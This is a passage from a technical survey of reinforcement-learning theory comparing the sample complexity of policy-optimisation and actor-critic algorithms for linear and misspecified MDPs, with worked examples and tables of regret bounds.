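where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. This is importance weighting. A trajectory that has become 10% more likely under the current policy gets a weight of 1.1, which makes the weighted average correct for the current policy. Over long trajectories such weights can become enormous, but the small NPG steps keep them below 2 for about (1−γ)√K updates. With K = 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²), or a million updates in the example, a batch lasts for 100 updates and each policy problem needs 10,000 batches.

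The batch size follows from the bonus. After J rounds the bonus has fallen roughly as 1/√J, and the critic's sampling error has to stay below it, so a batch needs about J trajectories. An average trajectory has 1/(1−γ) transitions. Without logarithms, Zanette and colleagues' final multiplication is

d × √K/(1−γ) × J × 1/(1−γ) = d³/((1−γ)¹³ε³)

where the factors are the number of policy problems, batches per problem, trajectories per batch and transitions per trajectory. In the example this is 10 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ × 10 = 10¹⁶. The powers of 1/ε compare as follows:

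| Factor | PC-PG | COPOE |
|---|---|---|
| Policy problems solved | 1/ε³ | log(1/ε) |
| Batches per problem | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Trajectories per batch | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε² |
| Total | 1/ε¹¹ | 1/ε³ |

The error floor in COPOE's theorem is 2√(2A𝓔)/(1−γ). Because 𝓔 contains a factor of ½, this equals the 0.40 floor from PC-PG's appendix. Zanette and colleagues also average the square root of the transfer error over all rounds and updates, so a few inaccurate critics raise the floor only slightly.

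The count is still very large. LSVI-UCB needs about 10⁸ transitions in the episodic version of the example, so COPOE's bound is far worse when the features are perfect, even allowing for the different settings. Zanette and colleagues' claim that COPOE nearly closes the gap with value-based methods holds only for the power of ε, not for the dependence on the horizon.

The approach also works for non-linear critics. *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a sample complexity of order 1/ε³ under a transfer-error assumption, compared with 1/ε⁸ for an earlier non-linear method. The algorithm measures how far two functions that nearly agree on the stored data can still differ at a new state-action pair, and it usually rebuilds the problem only if this difference is large. This replaces the test of whether the determinant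 of Λ has doubled, because a non-linear critic has no such matrix.

### Can anyone check the assumption?

Whether an MDP is linear depends only on the environment and the features. The transfer error also depends on the run of the algorithm, because its definition includes the policies, the bonuses and the cover, which are all random. Nobody can calculate it before the run, and the agent can't measure it afterwards because it doesn't know which states the optimal policy visits. A sceptic could say that the theorem assumes part of what it should prove, namely that the algorithm's critics are accurate in those states.

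Part of the defence is that the error always refers to the same comparator distribution, even though the best critic changes with every update, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* stresses. More importantly, Agarwal and colleagues derive the assumption from conditions that do not involve the algorithm. The transfer error is 0 in every linear MDP, and the disagreement within groups bounds it in an aggregated problem. In the tree game it is 0 for any policy, bonus and cover, so the randomness of the run does not affect it.

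Because of the bound by the ratio of visits, the assumption is also no stronger than the coverage assumptions in older work. Alfano and Rebeschini make the same kind of assumption for NPG and use a similar bound to interpret it as controlling both the mismatch between distributions and the error on the training distribution.

These arguments are convincing for the special cases, but assuming a small transfer error is not in general weaker than assuming a small worst-case error. Suppose there is one feature, the cover contains only pairs with φ = 0.1 and value 0.51, and the comparator visits a pair with φ = 1 and value 5. The function 5φ is within 0.01 of the true value at both. But the best fit on the cover has a weight of 5.1, so its error at the comparator's pair is 0.1, ten times the worst-case error of 5φ. Extrapolating from a narrow cover can magnify a small misfit in this way. The proof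 for PC-PG limits the problem because it uses the transfer-error assumption only in known states, but the assumption as stated covers all the comparator's states.

Neither PC-PG nor COPOE requires ε_bias as an input, which is a practical advantage. Their parameters depend on the target error and the size of the problem, and a larger misfit raises the error floor. A method that adds ζ to its bonus requires the value of ζ or a substitute.

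### Robustness at the rate 1/ε²

Zanette and colleagues left open whether one method can both tolerate transfer error and need only order 1/ε² samples when the linear model is exact. Reweighting limits how far back the agent can reuse data, because the weights grow as the policy changes. Bellman backups can use all the old data, but they spread errors from state to state.

Later papers found a middle ground. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that LSVI-UCB keeps similar guarantees if a linear model of the transitions is accurate on average over the visits of each policy, instead of at every pair. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to general value-based and model-based methods. In the linear case their regret bound over K episodes is

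√(d³H⁴K) + dH²ζK

up to logarithms, where ζ now limits the average error under any policy. Dividing by K gives the d³H⁴/ε² episodes of the original LSVI-UCB and a floor of dH²ζ, which is 1,000ζ in the example.

Their algorithm doesn't require ζ as an input. It starts with a guess of 1, halves the guess in each phase, and plays 1/(guess)² episodes per phase. As long as the guess is at least the true ζ, the returns of successive policies differ little. When they differ by more than a fixed multiple of the guess, the agent stops and goes back to the last policy that passed this test.

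This achieves the better rate but requires a stronger assumption than a small transfer error. In the tree game, a policy that goes right visits badly described positions in every episode. The average error under that policy is large, so ζ is large, even though the transfer error for the left-hand comparator is 0. Li and Yang's condition for general function classes also restricts higher moments of the error, up to the fourth. If the critic is off by 1 in a position that some policy visits one time in 10,000, and is exact elsewhere, ζ must therefore be at least 0.1 instead of 0.0001.

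None of these papers proves a sample complexity of 1/ε² under transfer error alone, and none proves that it is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that the obstacle is in the algorithms rather than the analysis, and that strong guarantees under misspecification require methods that change their policy in small steps, as PC-PG does.

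## How did the count for linear MDPs fall to the order of 1/ε²?

When the environment is exactly a linear MDP, the power of ε in the sample count depends mainly on how many updates can share a trajectory. The actor needs about H⁴ log A/ε² updates, or 14,000 in the running example, and the critic needs on the order of 1/ε² trajectories to be accurate to within ε. If each update requires new trajectories, the total is of order 1/ε⁴. If each batch is used for about H/ε successive updates, the total is of order 1/ε³, which COPOE achieves. If every trajectory is used for all later updates, the number of trajectories is no longer multiplied by the number of updates, and the total is of order 1/ε².

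COPOE has to reweight its old trajectories because a Monte Carlo return describes only the policy that produced it. A critic that learns from Bellman backups doesn't need to, because its regression uses single transitions, and the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a doesn't depend on which policy chose a. Transitions from all earlier episodes therefore remain valid samples. They may not cover the states the current policy visits, but the bonus accounts for that. The difficulty with reusing all the data is proving that the bonus is large enough.

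### The growing sum of critics

The bonus constant β is of order H√(d + log 𝒩), so it grows with the covering number 𝒩. This number can grow with every update, because the policy after k updates is a softmax of the sum of k critics. In *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain why this sum is a problem.

Without bonuses and cut-offs, each critic would be φ·w, and the sum of k critics would be φ·(w₁ + … + wₖ), which still takes only d numbers to describe. Cut-offs can make the sum harder to describe. Suppose there is a single feature x between 0 and 1, and two critics estimate 20x and 40x, both cut off at 10. The first becomes flat at x = ½ and the second at x = ¼. Their sum is 60x up to ¼, then 10 + 20x up to ½, and then 20. A thousand critics can put kinks in a thousand places, so describing the policy can take a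 thousand numbers.

Bonuses cause a similar problem, because each round has its own matrix Λ, and a sum of elliptical bonuses with different matrices is not an elliptical bonus. This problem is easier to control, because if the agent recomputes the bonus only when the determinant of Λ has doubled, it needs only a few hundred matrices per step for the whole run.

With one update per episode, log 𝒩 can therefore grow in proportion to K, which makes the regret bound useless. LSVI-UCB avoids this because its greedy policy depends only on the latest critic. Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, showed that the growth depends on how often the critic changes rather than how often the actor does, since repeated updates with the same critic only rescale one term of the sum. They also write that a simple optimistic actor-critic method cannot achieve sublinear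 regret when log 𝒩 grows in proportion to K. However, their argument shows only that the upper bound becomes useless, and the algorithm itself might still work.

The growing sum also makes the policy slow to run. After 14,000 updates, an agent with four actions has to evaluate 56,000 critic values to choose one move.

### Early ways around the problem

Cai and colleagues avoided the covering problem by assuming a linear mixture MDP, where the regression can pair each old episode with the value function that the agent had before playing it. This works because the transition probabilities are ψ(s,a,s′)·θₕ, so for any function V of the next state,

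E[V(s′)] = x_V(s,a)·θₕ, where x_V(s,a) = Σ ψ(s,a,s′)V(s′), summed over all next states s′

All the pairs therefore provide evidence about the same d numbers. In a linear MDP, by contrast, E[V(s′)] = φ(s,a)·w_V, and the weights w_V change with V. The agent has to recompute all the old targets with its newest V̄, which depends on the outcomes of the old episodes.

Cai and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order dH²√K, but it must compute the sum over next states in x_V. For a game with billions of positions, this is practical only if the sum can be computed with a shortcut.

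Zhong and Zhang stayed with linear MDPs but changed the policy less often. Their algorithm keeps each policy for B episodes and so makes K/B updates. The terms (I) and (III) of the regret decomposition show the trade-off. The actor's regret (I) is about H²√(BK), which grows with B. If each critic adds about d² to log 𝒩, then β is about dH√(K/B), and the bonus term (III) is about

βH√(dK) = d^(3/2)H²K/√B

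which shrinks as B grows. The two terms are equal when B = d^(3/2)√K, and each is then d^(3/4)H²K^(3/4). This is the leading term of Zhong and Zhang's regret bound, and it corresponds to d³H⁸/ε⁴ episodes. In the example that is 10¹¹ episodes, with about 10,000 policies that each last for ten million episodes. A comparison table by Tan and colleagues lists regret of order √K for this algorithm, which contradicts the sample complexity of order 1/ε⁴ in the same row.

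Liu and colleagues discard old batches but use each one for about H/ε updates. They also divide the N trajectories of a batch into H groups and use group h only for the regression at step h. The target V̄ₕ₊₁ then depends on groups h+1 to H and on older batches, but not on group h, so it is independent of the noise in group h. This independence removes the need for a covering argument, so β can be of order H√d instead of the dH used in LSVI-UCB.

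The resulting count is d²H⁶/ε³ episodes, or 10⁸ in the example. Collecting a new batch for every update raises it to d²H⁷/ε⁴, or 10⁹. Liu and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first computationally efficient one for linear MDPs whose episode count depends optimally on d.

The power of H seems too low. By the paper's lemmas, the average bonus at one step is of order √(d²H³/N), and the critic's overestimate is the sum of these bonuses over H steps. A batch therefore needs about d²H⁵/ε² trajectories, whereas the theorem uses d²H³/ε². The proof in the appendix includes the extra factor of H in the error, but the final choice of N doesn't account for it. With this correction, the count is d²H⁸/ε³, or 10¹⁰.

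Tan and colleagues object for a different reason. They suspect that the true count may be of order 1/ε⁴, because the analysis ignores the growth of the policy class. This objection seems mistaken when the agent splits its data. The policy at step h+1 depends only on the critics at step h+1, and those critics never use group h, so the policy stays independent of group h however many times it is updated while a batch is in use.

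### Sherman and colleagues: explore first, then stop clipping

Sherman and colleagues proved the first regret bound of order √K for policy optimisation in linear MDPs. Their algorithm first explores enough that the critic no longer needs a cut-off.

The cut-off only matters where data are scarce. If the regression error is at most about 1/H at every step, the estimates can exceed their proper range by about 1/H at the last step, 2/H at the step before, and so on. Over the whole game they overshoot by only about 1, and no cut-off is necessary. The algorithm calls a state known if

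√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ(s,a)) ≤ 1/(2βH) for every action a

where Λ₀ contains the data from a warm-up phase. With β = d^(3/2)H, each of these directions needs at least 4d³H⁴ effective samples, or 40 million in the example.

The warm-up ignores rewards and explores until every policy has at most an ε_cov probability of being in an unknown state at any given step. After that, the regression targets set the value of unknown states to 0. This also truncates values, but the set of known states is the same in every round, and within it the linear parts of the critics still add up to φ·(w₁ + … + wₖ).

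That leaves the bonuses, which involve about d log K different matrices per step with d² entries each, so log 𝒩 is of order d³, up to logarithms. This is why β is d^(3/2)H instead of dH.

The stated regret bound is of order

d²H^(7/2) √(K log A) · log⁴(dHK/δ)

which without logarithms gives d⁴H⁷/ε² episodes, or 10¹¹ in the example. The factor log⁴ becomes log⁸ in the episode count. For K = 10¹¹ and δ = 0.1, this factor alone is about 10¹².

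The high power of H comes from the warm-up, which takes about d⁴H⁵/ε_cov episodes. Neglecting the unknown states adds at most about H²ε_cov to the regret of each later episode, and Sherman and colleagues choose ε_cov to balance the two. Their final sum counts a regret of 1 for each warm-up episode, but that regret can be as large as H, so the factor should be H⁴ rather than H^(7/2).

If the goal is only to find one good policy, the agent needs fewer episodes than this conversion suggests, because it can leave the warm-up policies out of the final mixture. It then sets ε_cov to about ε/H² and needs about d⁴H⁷/ε episodes for the warm-up and d⁴H⁴/ε² for the main phase. The warm-up count grows only as 1/ε, but at ε = 1 it is still 10¹¹ episodes, compared with 10⁸ for the main phase.

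The bound also holds if an adversary changes the rewards after every episode, provided the agent then sees the whole reward function. No earlier method had achieved √K regret for that problem in linear MDPs.

### Cassel and Rosenberg: shrink the features

Cassel and Rosenberg (2024), in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization*, removed the separate exploration phase, or warm-up, which they criticise for ignoring rewards. Suppose the first move leads to one of two separate ten-step games, where each step is worth between zero and one point. In the first game, the first five steps are always worth a point each, and in the second they are worth nothing. The first game is then at least as good, whatever happens in the last five steps. A reward-free warm-up still has to explore both games to the end, but an agent that sees the rewards can soon abandon the second.

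Their algorithm, CFPO (Contracted Features Policy Optimization), shrinks the features wherever data are scarce:

φ̄(s,a) = φ(s,a) · σ(log K − c√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function and c is a constant. For K = 10⁷, log K is about 16, so the features keep 99.996% of their length when c times the square root is 6 and 0.005% when it is 26. Large regression errors occur only where features are nearly 0, so the estimates stay within about 2H without a cut-off.

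The agent divides the run into epochs, starting a new one and resetting its policy to uniform whenever the determinant of Λ has doubled at any of the H steps. The shrinkage and the bonus matrix stay fixed within an epoch, so the critics add up to one linear function plus a multiple of one bonus, however many updates the epoch contains. Describing the policy therefore takes about d² numbers, which makes log 𝒩 of order d² and β of order dH, the same as for LSVI-UCB.

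The shrunken features describe a modified game. Cassel and Rosenberg write their algorithm for losses between 0 and 1, and shrinking the features reduces both the loss and the probability that the game continues. When the game stops early, the player suffers no further loss, which in terms of rewards is like receiving a point for every remaining move. Every policy therefore scores at least as high in the modified game as in the real one, so a learner that comes close to the comparator's score in the modified game also comes close to the comparator's real score. This is why the proof doesn't need to limit the shrinkage along the comparator's path.

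Along the learner's own path, shrinkage removes at most a constant times c²φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, plus about 1/K, as a fraction of the features. The φᵀΛ⁻¹φ terms add up to about d log K per step, so the total loss from shrinkage grows only logarithmically with K. The bonuses contain the square root of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ and add up to √(dK).

The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is of order

√(d³H⁴K · log K · log(KH/δ)) + √(dH⁵K · log K · log A)

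The first term is the bonus term, and the second is the actor's regret, including the regret added by the resets. Each determinant can double about d log K times, so there can be about dH log K epochs across the H steps, or at most about 2,000 in the example when K = 10⁷. The actor's regret bound includes log A/η for each epoch instead of once, which multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of epochs.

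In episodes, the exploration term is d³H⁴/ε² and the reset term is dH⁵ log A/ε², or 10⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁶ in the example. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, the reset term is larger when H log A > d², which in the example would require games of more than 72 moves.

The bound has the same leading term as LSVI-UCB's, and the running time is comparable. But the displayed bound omits a term due to shrinkage, which can matter at moderate accuracy. The proof bounds this term by roughly 32dH²c² log(1 + K/d). The constant c must be at least of order β, which is 100 in the example, for the shrinkage to keep regression errors small. Even with c = 100, the shrinkage term's bound is several billion. The guarantee for ε = 1 therefore requires billions of episodes rather than 10⁷, and the main term dominates only for smaller ε.

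Liu and colleagues' earlier bound is also still better when the number of features, d, is large enough. Their stated d²H⁶/ε³ is smaller than d³H⁴/ε² when d > H²/ε, which means more than 100 features in the example. With the corrected power of H, that threshold rises to 10,000.

### A critic that does not evaluate the actor

Both remedies require linear features. Tan and colleagues asked whether an actor-critic method can achieve 1/ε² with a general class ℱ of possible critics, such as neural networks.

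In the easy case, ℱ is closed under truncated sums, meaning that the average of any number of clipped critics is again in ℱ. Tables have this property because averaging tables with entries between 0 and H gives another such table. Clipped linear functions don't have it, as the kinks in the earlier example show. When the property holds, the sum of past critics is a multiple of a single critic, and log 𝒩 doesn't grow with the number of updates. A simple algorithm that reuses all its data and evaluates the current policy is then enough.

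In the hard case, updating the critic rarely would limit the growth of the policy class, since only critic updates enlarge it, but this fails if the critic evaluates the current policy. The actor keeps changing between critic updates, so the critic soon evaluates a policy the agent no longer follows, and its optimism holds only for that old policy. Refitting the critic whenever its error becomes large would mean the updates are no longer rare.

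Tan and colleagues' solution, NORA (No-regret Optimistic Rare-switching Actor-critic), is to estimate the optimal values Q* instead. The regression target becomes the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, as in Q-learning:

r + max over a′ of f(s′,a′)

The actor's policy no longer appears in the target, so the covering argument only has to cover the critics. The agent keeps a set of critics whose squared error on all past data is close to the minimum, and uses the highest estimate in that set for each state-action pair. It recomputes the set only when the current critic fits the data clearly worse than the best alternative, and resets the policy to uniform each time.

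The number of episodes is of order

d_BE H⁵ log A/ε² + d_BE H⁴ log|ℱ|/ε²

where d_BE is the Bellman eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of data distributions on which a critic's Bellman error can be small on all the earlier distributions and yet large on the next one. A high value means that the agent can be surprised many times. For linear MDPs, d_BE is about d up to logarithms. The guarantee also assumes that ℱ contains Q* and that a suitable class contains the Bellman backup of every critic in ℱ. In rare problems, d_BE itself grows like the square root of the number of episodes, and the bound is then no longer of order 1/ε².

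This settles the rate, but it also removes most of the actor's role. Between resets the critic stays fixed, so repeated NPG updates push the policy towards the greedy one. A greedy agent with the same critic would have no regret against that critic and no lag behind it, so only the second term of the bound would remain. That term is essentially the bound for the value-based algorithm GOLF. The first term comes from updating the policy gradually, and NORA's theorem shows no statistical advantage from doing so.

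The experiments are consistent with this. They used a version of Tetris built as a linear MDP, and NORA used LSVI-UCB's bonuses instead of searching over critics. NORA did slightly worse than a rarely updated LSVI-UCB. The simpler algorithm for the easy case did better than both, and it avoided the covering problem because the critics in this experiment had no cut-off.

Tan and colleagues also show how earlier data can replace optimism in hybrid reinforcement learning. Optimism fixes the sign of the Bellman errors along the comparator's path. If an offline dataset covers that path, the critic is accurate there and the sign no longer matters. Without a bonus, the method also needs about c_off·d_BE·H⁴/ε² offline samples, where c_off measures the comparator's visits relative to the dataset. With c_off = 10 and d_BE = 10, this is 10⁶ samples. The agent can then fit its critic by ordinary regression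 instead of searching through a set of optimistic critics, which makes the method much easier to implement.

Offline data can also help an agent that stays optimistic. The regret bound then splits the state-action pairs into those the dataset covers well and those the agent has to explore. The algorithm doesn't need to know the split, because the bound holds for the best split.

Tan and colleagues compared deep-learning versions of the two non-optimistic methods with Cal-QL, an existing hybrid method. The version that approximately targets Q* did better than Cal-QL, and the one that evaluates the current policy did slightly worse. The better version omits the policy resets that the theorem relies on, so the result supports the choice of target more than the full algorithm.

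| Method | Setting | Episodes for error ε | Example, ε = 1 | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | linear mixture MDP | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | sums over next states; stores all critics |
| Zhong and Zhang | linear MDP | d³H⁸/ε⁴ | 10¹¹ | stores all critics, about 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | linear MDP | d²H⁶/ε³ as stated | 10⁸ | stores all critics, about 14,000 |
| Sherman and colleagues | linear MDP | d⁴H⁷/ε² as stated | 10¹¹ | separate warm-up; hundreds of bonus matrices per step |
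| Cassel and Rosenberg | linear MDP | (d³H⁴ + dH⁵)/ε² | 10⁷ plus lower-order cost | similar to LSVI-UCB |
| Tan and colleagues | general critics | (d_BE H⁴ log\|ℱ\| + d_BE H⁵)/ε² | 10⁶ if d_BE and log\|ℱ\| are about d | search over critics, which can be intractable |

The counts leave out constants and logarithms, including log A.

### Progress in 2026 and the remaining gap

Several papers from late 2026 address a harder problem, in which an adversary changes the rewards between episodes and the agent sees only the rewards on its own path. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret for this problem. Earlier efficient algorithms had achieved only K^(3/4) regret.

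Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization*, then improved the dependence on d and H. In the tabular version of their method, each state keeps its own action probabilities fixed for a block of episodes while other states continue to update. Rarely visited states have longer blocks, so each block contains enough visits to estimate the action values. For linear MDPs, feature regions replace the states, and matrices like Λ replace the visit counts. The regret is of order

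(d^(3/2)H^(11/4) + d^(7/4)H^(9/4))√K

For the special case of fixed rewards, this bound corresponds to about 4 × 10⁸ episodes in the example. The bound that Levy and colleagues list for the algorithm by Liu, Wei and Zhou, d⁵H^(9/2)√K, corresponds to 10¹⁹ episodes. The new result is a large improvement for adversarial rewards, but for fixed rewards its first term, expressed in episodes, is still H^(3/2) times Cassel and Rosenberg's main term.

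Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, reduced the regret of policy optimisation by a factor of H for linear mixture MDPs with the same kind of feedback. Their bound contains the number of states to the power 3/2, so it is of little use for a game with billions of positions.

With fixed rewards, the lower bound on regret corresponds to d²H³/ε² episodes, and CFPO's main term is dH times as large. In the example, these are 10⁵ and 10⁷ episodes. The value-based algorithm LSVI-UCB++ matches the lower bound for very small ε, partly by giving less weight to transitions with unpredictable outcomes. Cassel and Rosenberg noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet applied such variance-based techniques to policy optimisation with the usual KL-based update, even in the tabular case.

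Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) have now done this for tabular MDPs in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*. The usual bound on the actor's regret contains the term ηH²K/2 at each step, because it allows for critic values as large as H. Their analysis replaces H² with the variance of the critic's values over actions drawn from the actor's policy. Along the actor's path, these variances add up to about H² over the H steps of an episode, compared with H³ in the usual bound.

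The actor's regret, however, averages over the comparator's path, where the variances could be larger. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus equal to η times the variance in each state. The bonuses along the comparator's path cancel the variance term there, and only the bonuses along the actor's path remain in the bound. If the agent has the transition probabilities and receives the whole reward function after each episode, the number of updates falls from order H⁴ log A/ε² to H³ log A/ε², or from about 14,000 to 1,400 in the example.

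In a linear MDP, the actor's updates usually don't account for most of the sample count, so a similar result there would not be enough to reach d²H³/ε². The critic's bonuses would also have to shrink. The value-based proof can use a smaller bonus because its target, V*, is fixed. The critics in the algorithms of Sherman and colleagues and of Cassel and Rosenberg have no fixed target, because they estimate the value of a policy that changes after every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe a related obstacle for adversarial rewards: the value-based argument requires a close link between the current policy and the optimal one in each episode, but the mirror-descent bound compares them only in total over the whole run.

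## What changes when the algorithm resembles those used in practice?

In most of the algorithms above, the actor is a sum of stored critics and the critic explores using an elliptical bonus. In deep-learning methods such as PPO, the actor is instead a neural network with its own weights, and there is no matrix Λ from which to compute a bonus. Lin and colleagues designed an algorithm for linear MDPs that is closer to these methods. Its actor has its own parameters, and its critic explores through random noise in its training.

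### An actor that imitates the NPG step

The actor uses policy features x(s,a), a vector of d_x known numbers that may differ from φ(s,a). At each step of the episode it has a weight vector ω, and its policy is log-linear:

πₖ(a|s) = exp(x(s,a)·ωₖ) / Z(s)

The exponent x(s,a)·ωₖ is the logit of action a. With d_x = 10, storing the current policy for all ten steps of the game takes only 100 numbers.

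An NPG update multiplies each probability by exp(ηQ̄ₖ(s,a)), so the new logits should be

zₖ(s,a) = x(s,a)·ωₖ + η Q̄ₖ(s,a)

If the critic were linear in x, with weights w, the actor could simply move to ωₖ + ηw. But the critic has cut-offs and some form of optimism, so there is usually no ω that produces exactly these logits. Lin and colleagues therefore choose the ω that comes closest, by least squares:

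ωₖ₊₁ = the ω that minimises Σ ρ(s,a) [x(s,a)·ω − zₖ(s,a)]²

This is called projected NPG. The sum runs over a small set of state-action pairs, the coreset, with weights ρ(s,a) that add up to 1. The agent doesn't need to visit these pairs, because the regression only uses the critic's estimates at them. The agent still has to explore the environment to make those estimates accurate.

A good coreset covers all directions in the space of policy features. Let G be the average of xxᵀ over the coreset, and define

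χ = the maximum of √(x(s,a)ᵀ G⁻¹ x(s,a)) over all states and actions

A linear function whose root-mean-square value on the coreset is e is then at most χe anywhere. For example, if there are two one-hot features with coreset weights of 0.99 and 0.01, then χ = 10, so the error on the second feature can be ten times the root-mean-square error. Equal weights reduce χ to √2.

Choosing the pairs and weights that minimise χ is known in statistics as G-optimal design. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem shows that the minimum is χ = √d_x if the features span the space and form a compact set, and that d_x(d_x + 1)/2 pairs are enough. For d_x = 10, this gives χ ≈ 3.2 with at most 55 pairs. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds a coreset with χ ≤ √(2d_x). It runs once, before learning, and needs only the features. But each iteration has to find the pair that the current coreset covers worst, which requires either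 a pass over every position in the game or a shortcut for this search.

The agent needs less computation when it plays, since computing the action probabilities for one episode takes about d_x·H·A = 400 multiplications. An actor that stores 14,000 critics with elliptical bonuses needs about 56 million, and Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm, whose critics add up to a short formula, needs about 4,000. The guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, but the agent can avoid storing every ω by drawing the round number before training and keeping only that round's policy.

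### A critic that explores through noise

The critic starts from the usual regression, with the loss ℓ(w) = ½ Σ [φ·w − r − V̄]² + ½‖w‖². Instead of solving it exactly and adding a bonus, the agent runs gradient descent and adds random noise at every step:

w ← w − α∇ℓ(w) + σ√α · ν

Here α is the step size, σ sets the amount of noise, and ν is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This method is called Langevin Monte Carlo. The weights keep moving around the least-squares solution ŵ instead of settling there, and their final position is approximately a random draw from a normal distribution centred on ŵ. Acting on a random draw from the plausible parameters is called Thompson sampling, an old idea for exploration.

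The noise explores because its effect is larger where data are scarce. With a single feature, let e = w − ŵ be the deviation from the solution. The gradient is Λe, so each step changes e to (1 − αΛ)e + σ√α·ν. The variance v stops changing when v = (1 − αΛ)²v + σ²α, which gives

v = σ² / (Λ(2 − αΛ))

The standard deviation is therefore roughly proportional to σ/√Λ, just as the elliptical bonus is proportional to β/√Λ. Lin and colleagues prove that, with d features, the standard deviation of φ·w is between 0.5 and 0.82 times σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) if the descent runs for long enough.

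In an earlier example, an agent had tried one action 99 times and another 3 times, with fitted values of 6 and 4. With one-hot features, σ = 10 and Lin and colleagues' step size, the two estimates have standard deviations of about 0.8 and 3.6. With a single draw of each, the second action's estimate is higher than the first's only about 29% of the time. The critic therefore repeats the noisy descent M times and uses the largest of the M estimates for each state-action pair, subject to the usual cut-off. With M = 10, the largest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives values of about 7.3 and 9.5, compared with 7 and 9 under the elliptical bonus.

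The proof requires optimism at all state-action pairs at once, so M must grow in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, with 10⁸ episodes and a failure probability of 0.1, Lin and colleagues' formula gives about 480 estimates per step of the game.

In theory, noise requires more samples than a bonus. Ensuring optimism requires σ of order dH, the size of the usual bonus constant. But a random vector with d components is about √d times as long as its typical size in any one direction, and the proof must allow for a state-action pair whose features point along the noise. The critic can therefore overestimate by up to d^(3/2)H√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), compared with dH√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for the bonus. The number of episodes scales with the square of this ratio, so noise requires d times as many. Lin and colleagues note that the known bounds for Thompson sampling in one-step linear problems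 are worse than those for bonuses by the same factor.

With ten features, noisy descent offers no compensating advantage over the bonus. The bonus requires inverting a 10 × 10 matrix, which is trivial. Noisy descent must run for at least 2κ_Λ steps times a logarithm, where κ_Λ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Λ and can be almost as large as the number of stored trajectories. Noise becomes attractive when the critic is a neural network with millions of weights, a case the theorems don't cover. Λ would then be far too large, while adding noise to the gradient would still be easy.

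### The two theorems

Lin and colleagues analyse the algorithm with on-policy and with off-policy data. In both cases, with high probability, the mixture of all K policies is within about ε plus a projection error of the best policy. The number of trajectories is of order

on-policy: d⁴H⁸/ε⁴

off-policy: (d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε²

With d_x = 10, this gives about 10¹² trajectories for the on-policy agent and 10⁸ for the off-policy agent in the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms. The on-policy agent makes 14,000 updates with 10⁸ trajectories each, while the off-policy agent makes one update per trajectory.

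The proof splits the regret into the same three terms as the proof for bonuses. In the off-policy case, the overestimates along the learner's path add up to at most √(d⁴ + d²d_x)·H²√K. Only the actor's term changes, because every projection can move the actor slightly off the NPG path.

The actor also works with an ordinary elliptical bonus. The sample count is then d³H⁸/ε⁴ on-policy and (d³ + d·d_x)H⁴/ε² off-policy, or 10¹¹ and 10⁷ respectively. The off-policy count matches the main term for Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm.

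The projection makes the off-policy rate possible. For a sum of stored critics, the covering number 𝒩 can grow with every update, but a log-linear policy always has d_x parameters per step. If two weight vectors differ by at most Δ/(4H), every logit differs by at most the same amount (since the features have length at most 1), the action probabilities differ by at most Δ/(2H) in total, and the value of the next state changes by at most Δ/2. An accuracy of Δ therefore requires at most (1 + 8HR/Δ)^d_x policies, where R is the largest length ω can reach.

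R grows only as fast as √K if the regressions are solved exactly, because each update moves ω by at most a multiple of η. In the example with K = 10⁸, one-hot policy features and Δ = H/K, the policies add about 330 to log 𝒩, compared with 10¹⁰ if each of the 10⁸ critics added d² = 100. This argument is much simpler than Sherman and colleagues' warm-up or Cassel and Rosenberg's shrunken features. With on-policy data there are no policies to cover, so the projection reduces computation but not the number of samples needed.

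### How closely must the actor fit the critic?

The simplicity has a price. The guarantee assumes that the policy features can reproduce the new logits to within a small error at every state-action pair, for every critic that the algorithm might produce. The logits consist of x·ωₖ, which the actor can already represent, and ηQ̄ₖ. The question is therefore how well a linear function of x can fit the critic. Suppose that for every critic there is a w such that

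|x(s,a)·w − Q̄ₖ(s,a)| ≤ b for all states and actions

The weights ωₖ + ηw then give logits within ηb of their targets everywhere. The regression may return different weights because it uses only the coreset. These weights fit the coreset at least as well, so the two sets of logits differ by at most ηb in root-mean-square on the coreset. They therefore differ by at most χηb anywhere, and the actor's logits are within (1 + χ)ηb of their targets.

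If no logit in a state is off by more than m, no log-probability is off by more than 2m, where one m comes from the logit and the other from the normalisation. The KL divergence between the comparator and the actor is then at most 2(1 + χ)ηb larger than after an exact NPG step. This amount enters the mirror-descent bound in every round. Dividing by η and adding up the H steps gives an error floor of at most

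2H(1 + χ)b

apart from the error of solving the regression inexactly, which shrinks exponentially with the number of gradient steps. The step size cancels out. Smaller steps make each error smaller, but the actor needs proportionally more of them.

With H = 10 and the best coreset for d_x = 10, the floor is about 83b. On a scale of 0 to 10, keeping the floor below 1 requires the features to fit every critic to within 0.012 at every position and move.

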